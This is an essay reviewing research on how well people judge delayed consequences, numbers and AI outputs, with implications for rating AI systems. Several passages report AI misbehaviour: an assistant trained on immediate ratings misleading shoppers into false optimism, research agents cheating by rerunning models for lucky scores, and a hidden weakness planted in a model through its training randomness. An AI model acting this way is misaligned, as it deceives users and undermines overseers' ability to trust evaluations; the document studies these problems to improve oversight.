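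Smith, Battaglia and Vul offer a good explanation for the mixed results in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*. They gave the same students three versions of a problem in which a ball swings on a cord and flies off when the cord is cut. The students moved a bucket to catch the ball in one version, chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket in another, and drew the ball's path on paper in the third. Their average positions correlated with the correct ones at 0.97 in the catching task and 0.99 in the cutting task. But only 6% of the students drew all four paths correctly, and only 22% drew paths that were even roughly right.

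The physics and the causal distance were the same in all three versions, so the difference came from how the researchers asked. A rater may therefore notice that a glass is about to fall when watching a video of a household robot, but miss the same danger in a written plan. Smith and colleagues also showed students the swinging ball before asking them to draw its path. This changed the drawings, but the researchers found no sign that the students were using better physics.

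### Learning about delayed effects

People can predict an effect more easily when they have learned what causes it, and a delay between cause and effect can interfere with that learning. Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989) asked people to judge how strongly pressing a computer's space bar made a triangle flash. Each press had a 75% chance of producing a flash, after a delay of 0 to 16 seconds. People judged the connection to be weaker as the delay grew. When the delay exceeded two seconds, they could not distinguish the working bar from one that did nothing.

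Two seconds can't be the limit, because people worked out that seeds grow into plants. In *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality* (2003), Buehner and May found that the effect of a delay depended on how long people expected the cause to take. They also found that the earlier procedure confounded delay with weaker evidence. Someone who keeps pressing the bar during an eight-second delay will see a flash right after a press that didn't cause it and nothing right after the press that did. In *Abolishing the effect of reinforcement delay on human causal learning* (2004), Buehner and May removed the effect of delay altogether. In a 2006 experiment by Buehner and McGregor, people who expected a long delay even gave higher ratings to a slow cause than to a fast one.

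Knowing how a cause might work seems to help in the same way. Mendelson and Shultz (1976) showed young children a box with two holes and a second box containing a bell. The bell always rang five seconds after a marble was dropped in the first hole. It sometimes rang just after a marble was dropped in the second hole, but not when that was the only marble dropped. Most children thought the second hole made the bell ring. When a tube seemed to join the boxes, so that a marble might need time to roll down it, they favored the first.

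*Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours* (Zhang and Rottman, 2023) tested delays closer to those of ordinary life. For 16 days, 200 people checked their phones for a message saying whether they had "taken" an imaginary medicine and a later one saying whether they had pain. The delay between the two messages was about 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours. For half of the people, pain followed on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight days without it. For the other half, the medicine prevented pain to the same degree.

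People learned more slowly when the delay was longer, but by the end all four groups had learned the connection about equally well. The Psychonomic Society's *What could possibly have caused this?* adds that predictions in the second half of the study were still somewhat weaker with longer delays. The task was also much easier than most real ones, because participants knew which single cause to watch, received text messages reminding them to look, and had sixteen trials. A city that makes its buses free has to notice the possible causes itself and gets only one trial.

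### Accumulation

Well-educated people can get a question about near consequences wrong even when it is exactly defined. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store during each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%), but only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were.

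The number of people in the store is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down, and the people entering and leaving are flows. In the graph, more people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered afterward, so the store was fullest at minute 13. The net loss after minute 13 was much larger than the net gain before it, so the store was emptiest at the end. The question requires no arithmetic, but about 30% of the students said the store was fullest when it was filling fastest, and a similar share said it was emptiest when it was emptying fastest.

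A shorter version from the same research makes the mistake easier to see:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| People leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

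The store empties fastest in minute 9, when it still holds one more person than it did at the start. It is emptiest in minute 12. The bottom row is a running total that anyone can work out, but the participants had to think of calculating it themselves.

Cronin and colleagues call this mistake of assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows the correlation heuristic. People who make it may think that a government's debt falls when its deficit falls, although debt falls only when the government runs a surplus. Many people also think that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will stop rising if emissions merely level off. A rater could easily approve AI-generated economic advice that contains this error.

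Making the task easier did little. With only 12 minutes of data on a line graph, 52% knew when the store was fullest, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Replacing the graph with a table or text didn't help, and neither did replacing the shoppers with water in a bathtub. In another experiment, undergraduates could leave early once they had answered everything correctly. The researchers told them which answers were wrong but not why. On the question of when the store was fullest, 16% were right on the first attempt, and 15% of the rest on the second. After six attempts, 81% had answered it correctly, and none of the rest succeeded within the hour.

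*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the format of these tasks, especially the use of graphs, may conceal what people understand. This may explain some of the errors, but Cronin and colleagues had already given some people the same data as text, and only 47% of them knew when the store was fullest. Errors caused by the format would still be a problem for raters, since AI systems often present their evidence in graphs.

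### Years ahead

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of how well experts predict political and economic events. The project ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated how likely three possible outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, an expert might divide ten points among GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

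Tetlock told The Washington Times (2012) that forecasters can beat chance by a good margin in the short term, but that this gets harder the further ahead they predict. According to an article he co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, most experts do only slightly better than chance when predicting five years ahead. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) expresses doubt that anyone can do much better than chance at 15 to 20 years.

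These averages combine questions about things that change at very different speeds. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. None of them could have practised on 25-year forecasts and learned from the results, but the nuclear specialists may have known more about the steps a country has to take to build a bomb.

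For subjects that change slowly, a high share of correct forecasts can be misleading. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has a 5% chance of happening within five years, 10% within ten and 22% within 25. Someone who always predicts "no change" will therefore be right 95% of the time at five years and 78% at 25, without knowing anything about the subject. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat those rates.

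Long-range forecasters also have trouble finding out whether they were right. Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if the government agency that measured the quantity in question stops doing so reliably.

When outcomes aren't yet known, discussion may not make up for their absence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together subject specialists and generalists with good forecasting records. The two groups spent four months discussing threats to humanity's survival, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI, and neither group changed the other's mind much. At most one group's estimates can be right, and nobody will soon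 find out which, if either. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, which discusses a tournament of this kind, compares the long-range forecasts to opinion polls.

### Distance or missing feedback?

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, far beyond any political forecast, because they know the laws of motion very precisely and almost nothing disturbs the Moon's path. They can also test their method on every eclipse that happens before the one they are predicting.

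| What people judge | Delay | Outside influences | Do people see results? | How well they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a block tower will fall | Seconds | Almost none | Yes, at once | Right 66% of the time |
| When a store was fullest | None | None | They could work it out from the data | 44% of graduate students right |
| Whether a medicine affects pain | Up to 21 hours | Some chance variation | Yes, every day | About as well as with no delay |
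| Politics five years ahead | Years | Many | Late, if at all | Most experts barely beat chance |
| The date of an eclipse | Up to centuries | Almost none | Yes, for earlier eclipses | Very accurate, by calculation |

The rows differ in many ways, so the table isn't conclusive, but it suggests that delay alone does little harm. Delay does harm when outside events have time to interfere, or when people don't find out what happened or forget what came before it. The top two rows also show that being close to a cause or consequence isn't enough to judge it reliably. A person also has to be able to see what matters, and either know the right rule or have a way to work out the answer.

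Outside influences and missing feedback probably cause most of the errors, and they need different remedies. Even someone with perfect feedback can't predict an election that depends on a scandal nobody has uncovered yet, and can at best give an honest probability. Somebody may be able to supply missing feedback, however. Tetlock recommends that forecasters make numerical predictions and score them over long periods, which he admits could take decades. Knowledge can also replace some feedback, as it seems to have done for the people who expected a delay between cause and effect.

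This suggests splitting the question for a rater judging the free buses. Other cities may already have tried free fares, so the rater can look for results showing whether bus use increased. But whether this city's traffic will be lighter in five years depends on too many other things for a rater's confident answer to deserve much weight.

### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of feedback by having the same people rate an AI shopping assistant on the same advice before and after buyers learned the outcome. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customers could not. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question the assistant before deciding whether to buy. The customers then rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something learned whether it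 met the requirement and could keep it or return it. All the customers then rated the assistant again.

The study involved 200 people and two versions of the assistant. The researchers had trained one on ratings given straight after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

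| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customers' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit score was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the highest possible score was 1.

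One assistant was much worse than the other, but customers' ratings barely reflected this until they saw the outcome. For the worse assistant, customers' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

The causal chain from advice to result was very short. Anyone with the product details could have checked at once whether the television had 8K resolution. The customers failed because they lacked that information and the assistant could mislead them about it. So the experiment is good evidence that hidden results can ruin a judgement, but it doesn't test whether hindsight would help with a long chain, such as the one from free buses to lighter traffic.

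Liang and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value is how well things turn out on average in a simulation that doesn't take the conversation as evidence about the products. An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving good advice or by making the customer too optimistic. Excess optimism doesn't improve the simulated products, so training on the hindsight value gives the assistant no incentive to encourage it. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

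In training, a larger language model played both the customer and the judge. The human study shows that people preferred the results of this training once they knew the outcome, but it doesn't show how well the training would work with human raters.

An inaccurate simulation is also a problem, even if the assistant can't exploit it. Simulating a purchase mostly means looking up whether the television has the right feature, but simulating free buses would mean predicting how thousands of people change their habits. If the prediction were wrong, raters would confidently reward bad advice, so somebody would have to judge the simulation before raters relied on it. Liang and colleagues accept that processes with many stages may need a more elaborate method than theirs.

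### Results that are too dangerous to see

A city can try free buses and wait to see what happens, but some results can't safely be observed at all. Charlie Griffin argues this in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on UK AISI's alignment team. Griffin asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, as quickly as they take over the work of making AI more capable.

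Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but if it fails they may die. Testing it in a dish is safe but may not reveal what it does to a person. Similarly, a developer that wants AI systems to make money can let a system trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally let it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but even the riskiest would give an irresponsible developer some useful information.

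Even vague tasks can get feedback from their consequences. It is hard to tell whether a document about a company's culture is good, but the company can see whether profits rise. A research idea for making AI more capable eventually leads to better or worse test scores.

The most direct test of alignment research would be to release an AI system far more capable than people and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. The safe substitute is to ask human evaluators whether the research looks good, but Griffin thinks it may be unwise to train AI systems to pass that test. The RLHS experiment somewhat supports this view, since customers liked both assistants equally until they saw the results.

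How serious this is depends partly on whether lessons from today's systems apply to much more capable ones. If capabilities grow gradually, researchers can learn from each generation's small failures before building the next. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has so far been fast but continuous, and found this reassuring. Continuous progress is less reassuring if the most dangerous failures appear only once a system is capable enough to carry them out, because researchers would have learned from earlier generations how to handle different failures.

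Another reader compared officials deciding whether to trust such research to the US Army officers who had to take physicists' word that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The reader suggested that different specialists might each vouch for one part of the argument, but would not risk the world on that approach. If the case for a system's safety had 20 steps and specialists were independently right about each of them 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error would be 18%. Someone would also have to judge whether the 20 steps together were enough to show that the system was safe.

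## Numbers, measurements and explicit criteria

Some of the steps in an argument that an AI system is safe will be numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests it refused. People won't necessarily judge those steps well. The household sum suggests that they can, but most graduate students failed to identify the minute when the department store was fullest, even though that question has an exact answer.

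Judging a quantity can mean several things. Someone buying a used car can read its mileage off the dashboard, guess it from the worn seats, or decide whether the car meets a rule such as "under 50,000 miles". Reading the dashboard is easy, and the only real risk is a tampered odometer. The accuracy of a guess depends on how many worn seats the buyer has seen. Two buyers could easily disagree about whether a car is "in good condition", whereas the mileage rule leaves nothing to interpret, though a car that meets it may still have a failing engine.

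People sometimes estimate very well without measuring. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Some guesses were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Everyone in a group had seen the same irrelevant number, so the error was systematic.

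### Percentages and counts

Exact figures can mislead people even when they have all the information they need. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) used a problem about screening a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6% of the women without cancer. The task is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer.

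David Eddy had reported in 1982 that about 95 out of 100 physicians answered a very similar problem with a figure of around 75%. The right answer is 7.8%:

P(cancer, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

The reason is much easier to see with counts. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and only eight of them have cancer.

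Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. In their first study, students reasoned correctly on 16% of problems that used percentages and 46% of problems that used counts. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, while someone working from percentages has to remember to multiply by the disease's prevalence. Most people still get these problems wrong with counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of studies and found that about 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

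Both versions of the question were equally precise, so precision alone can't explain who got it right. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring AI systems. If 1% of an AI agent's actions are harmful and an automated filter has the error rates of this screening test, about 92% of the actions it flags are harmless. A reviewer would probably understand "8 of every 103 alarms are real" better than "the filter detects 80% of harmful actions".

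### Rubrics and component scores

A rubric is a list of criteria for raters to apply, often with a separate score for each. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes using a similar method in the Israeli army, where his assessments of officer candidates had predicted almost nothing. He designed a new interview for recruits, in which interviewers asked factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and scored each trait before moving on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old overall impressions had, though still far from perfectly. The interviewers resented this method, so Kahneman let them add an intuitive rating at the end, which predicted performance about as well as the sum. Intuition may have been useful here because the interviewers had to collect the facts first.

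Job interviewers also agree more when employers standardise the questions and the scoring, according to a review of 111 estimates of interviewer agreement (Conway, Jako and Goodman, 1995). Because disagreement limits how accurate ratings can be, the correlation between interview ratings and job performance could be at most an estimated 0.34 for unstructured interviews, compared with 0.67 for highly structured ones.

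*The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies, mostly from education, and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more consistent, especially when each rubric covers one topic, splits the work into components, and comes with worked examples or training. It did not find that a rubric by itself makes the scores valid.

This fits the lens model. Statistical formulas beat experts largely because they are consistent, and a rubric gives a person some of that consistency. It improves matching only if the criteria are weighted appropriately. If a rubric for AI-written research reports awards points for the number of citations, raters will agree closely on those points even when the citations don't support the report's claims.

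### Exponential growth

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. Suppose a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index will be around 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

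Showing the series as a graph didn't solve the problem. Explaining exponential growth to people didn't improve their answers, and neither did daily experience with growth processes.

A rater judging pension advice could underestimate compound growth. At 7% a year, a fund grows to 7.6 times its original size in 30 years. A rater who instead adds 7% of the original sum each year gets only 3.1 times, and might reject a correct projection as absurdly optimistic. They could check the projection with a calculator in seconds, but will do so only if they doubt their own estimate.

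### How much faster does AI make a programmer?

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether professionals can estimate a quantity in their own daily work (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

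| Who estimated it | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

After hours of using the tools, the developers still had the direction wrong. Yet they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it.

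Developers find out how long every task takes, so they have had years to learn to recognize a long one. But they do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. The experiment calculated the slowdown from times the developers reported for each task. The same developers could therefore report times accurately and still misjudge AI's effect, because working out that effect required a comparison that only the experiment could make.

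The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks done with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

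METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed the tasks where AI should help most. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing the work had also become harder, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

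Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid the selection problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how using either compares with working without AI.

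Developers who said in 2026 that AI made them faster may well have been right, but they may not have known by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Some difference between speed and value is reasonable, because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

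A discrepancy within the value questions is harder to explain away. The researchers wrote two of them to be roughly equivalent, so someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that about half its value was possible without AI. The answers differed noticeably. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, and the researchers lean weakly towards thinking that knowing about the earlier experiment had made them more realistic. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents with the most extreme claims, and both respondents' claims looked exaggerated.

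### Code that passes its tests

Developers can avoid some of these errors by measuring outputs with a program. For code, the obvious measure is whether it passes its tests. The result is exact and reproducible, but it is useful only if passing the tests is close to what people want from the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, using a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about whether the code did its main job, had adequate tests and documentation, met formatting standards, and was otherwise well written. None of the 15 was good enough to add to its project without changes. Four had passed all the original tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and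 three had poor documentation. The reviewers guessed that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

A larger comparison by METR (2026) dealt with both problems. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

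That 68% is a useful measure of how noisy expert judgement can be, though the reviewers lacked some of their usual automated checks. The maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so the figure doesn't mean they thought a third of the human work was bad. Much of the disagreement was probably about where to set the threshold for acceptance, as it is among physicians with different cut-offs for treating pneumonia.

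To allow for the noise, the researchers divided each AI model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some of these for poor style, but others had bugs that the tests missed, either breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the original problem.

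The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Also, the newest model in the comparison was from 2025.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that the tests in such benchmarks can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution, so a different but equally good one may fail. METR's maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution among the failures for only one problem. Once the problems and their solutions enter training data, a pass may also partly reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this contamination as a reason to stop relying on the benchmark.

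Newer models haven't closed the gap between benchmarks and useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Research scored on benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took people out of the scoring almost entirely. During an Anthropic fellowship programme, they set up AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to do alignment research on their own. The agents tried to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. There were ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and three to five benchmarks for each kind. The score on one benchmark was the share of the possible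 improvement that a method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the shares from n benchmarks using the geometric mean, which meant multiplying them together and taking the nth root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53% but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by ignoring a benchmark.

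The highest-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These methods also nearly always helped in an open-ended audit, in which another AI model invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. It seems much harder to satisfy several imperfect measures by accident than to satisfy one.

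The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than it looks. The agents could revise their methods after seeing a score, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because success is measured by an objective benchmark rather than judged by fallible people. That seems only partly right, since people chose the benchmarks after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and some scores came from AI models grading free-form answers.

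The numerical rules could also miss harm. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. But if the training had done no harm, some of the ten scores should have risen. A person looking at all the results together can notice a pattern that would be missed by applying a rule to each result separately.

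The researchers' monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the cheating produced a winning method, though models can learn to exploit a flawed measure in more damaging ways during training. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that lacks benchmarks, including the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

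### Forced choices and rating scales

Numbers that come from raters also depend on the format of the question. A common format is the forced choice, such as "Is this comment toxic, yes or no?" *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater thinks both answers are reasonable. For example, the comment may be a joke between friends, or the instructions may not define "toxic".

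Suppose 35% of raters answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and 65% answer "no". Every rater may have thought only one answer was reasonable, in which case 35% consider "toxic" a reasonable description. But the same answers would result if 20% thought only "yes" was reasonable, 50% thought only "no" was, and 30% accepted both and split evenly when they had to choose. In that case, 50% consider "toxic" reasonable. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

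Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover raters' underlying opinions from forced choices alone unless the task tells them what to do when several answers seem right. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and define it clearly. Otherwise, they suggest asking at least some raters to tick every answer they find reasonable.

The rating format can change which AI judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, the usual forced-choice comparison ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Nobody had asked the human raters to tick every reasonable answer, so the researchers modelled what they would have ticked under a range of assumptions. The results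 therefore show how much the format could matter but don't establish how much it did.

Preference training has a similar weakness. If most raters find two chatbot replies equally good and pick the longer one only because they have to choose, the Bradley-Terry model will give the longer reply a higher quality score.

The choice of rating scale has a subtler effect on agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students could use fractions, so no scale was finer than another. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores to each item and the items differ. The correlation between the students' average scores and those of six AI judges was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. For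 judgements of truthfulness, it ranged from 0.40 on the 0–10 scale to 0.57 on 0–5. Two studies that use different scales could therefore reach different conclusions about whether an AI judge can stand in for people.

The students' own averages looked extremely reliable, with values of 0.94 or more on every scale. But averaging 12 people's scores removes most of their random error. If the reliability of a 12-person average is R, the reliability of one person's scores is R / (12 − 11R), which gives a much less flattering picture for the 0–5 scale:

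| What the students judged | Average of 12 raters | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two sentences are | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| How toxic a text is | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Moral choices | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| The quality of a summary | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot answers to open-ended questions | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Whether an answer is truthful | 0.88 | 0.38 |

There were only 25 items of each kind, so small differences between rows mean little. Truthfulness has the lowest figure, even though it more plausibly has a ground truth than toxicity or summary quality does. Li and colleagues note that truthfulness is hard to score without reference information. A student who doesn't know the relevant fact has to guess, even when giving a score from 0 to 5.

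## Checking an answer compared with producing one

A student who can look up the relevant fact doesn't have to guess whether an answer is truthful, even if they couldn't have written the answer themselves. Similarly, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work.

Supervising AI depends heavily on answers being easier to check than to produce, because raters increasingly judge work they couldn't have done themselves. But checking is sometimes only slightly easier, or no easier at all. For example, a rater can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, but if someone claims that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, there is nothing to multiply. The claim is true, but to confirm it by hand, the rater would have to try dividing 8,053 by all 24 prime numbers from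 2 to 89.

### Leike's argument

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a general case for relying on checking being easier than producing. He wanted AI systems to produce alignment research and people to check it, which makes sense only if checking the research is easier than doing it.

He thinks checking an answer is easier than producing one in most fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. Employers assess their staff's work in much less time than the work took.

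Most of these people have something to help them judge, though. The fans have a scoreboard, and the phone's owner can use the phone for a week. Leike points out that buyers of nutritional supplements have no such help. Many supplements don't contain what the label promises, and buyers without a laboratory can only take them and see how they feel.

Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper may take over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which Leike considers very high. This agreement is less impressive after correcting for chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so Cohen's kappa is only about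 0.39. The committees could also have agreed on papers that were wrong.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is really yours. Checking can also become much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will find nothing wrong in the training code.

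One reader of Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought the argument missed the main problem, which is that developers who select research because it looks promising to reviewers also select whatever fools reviewers. That objection is weak when a rater can check an answer by multiplying two numbers, but strong when the rater has only an impression to go on.

### Running it

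The most direct way to check an output is to try it. A rater who runs a program needs to know what it should do and which cases to try, but doesn't need to understand the code. This misses errors that appear only in cases nobody tried, like the bugs METR's maintainers found in code that had passed its tests. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, notes that AI can now write many of the tests too. This saves work, but someone still has to judge whether they are the right tests.

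Some code is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, because it might attack the computer it runs on. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. His talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which people judged whether AI-written solutions to coding problems were correct, without running them or writing tests. He says people were not very good at it. They did slightly better on average when an AI critic pointed out possible bugs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

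### Following a proof

A person can check a mathematical proof without being able to discover it. They need to know the definitions and recognize whether each step follows from earlier ones. Even experts can miss a false step in a long proof, as happened with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. This 2008 conjecture implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage over ordinary ones when the data are random. In a 2019 post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Scott Aaronson celebrated a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein. According to an update to the post, Keller and Klein retracted the proof after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

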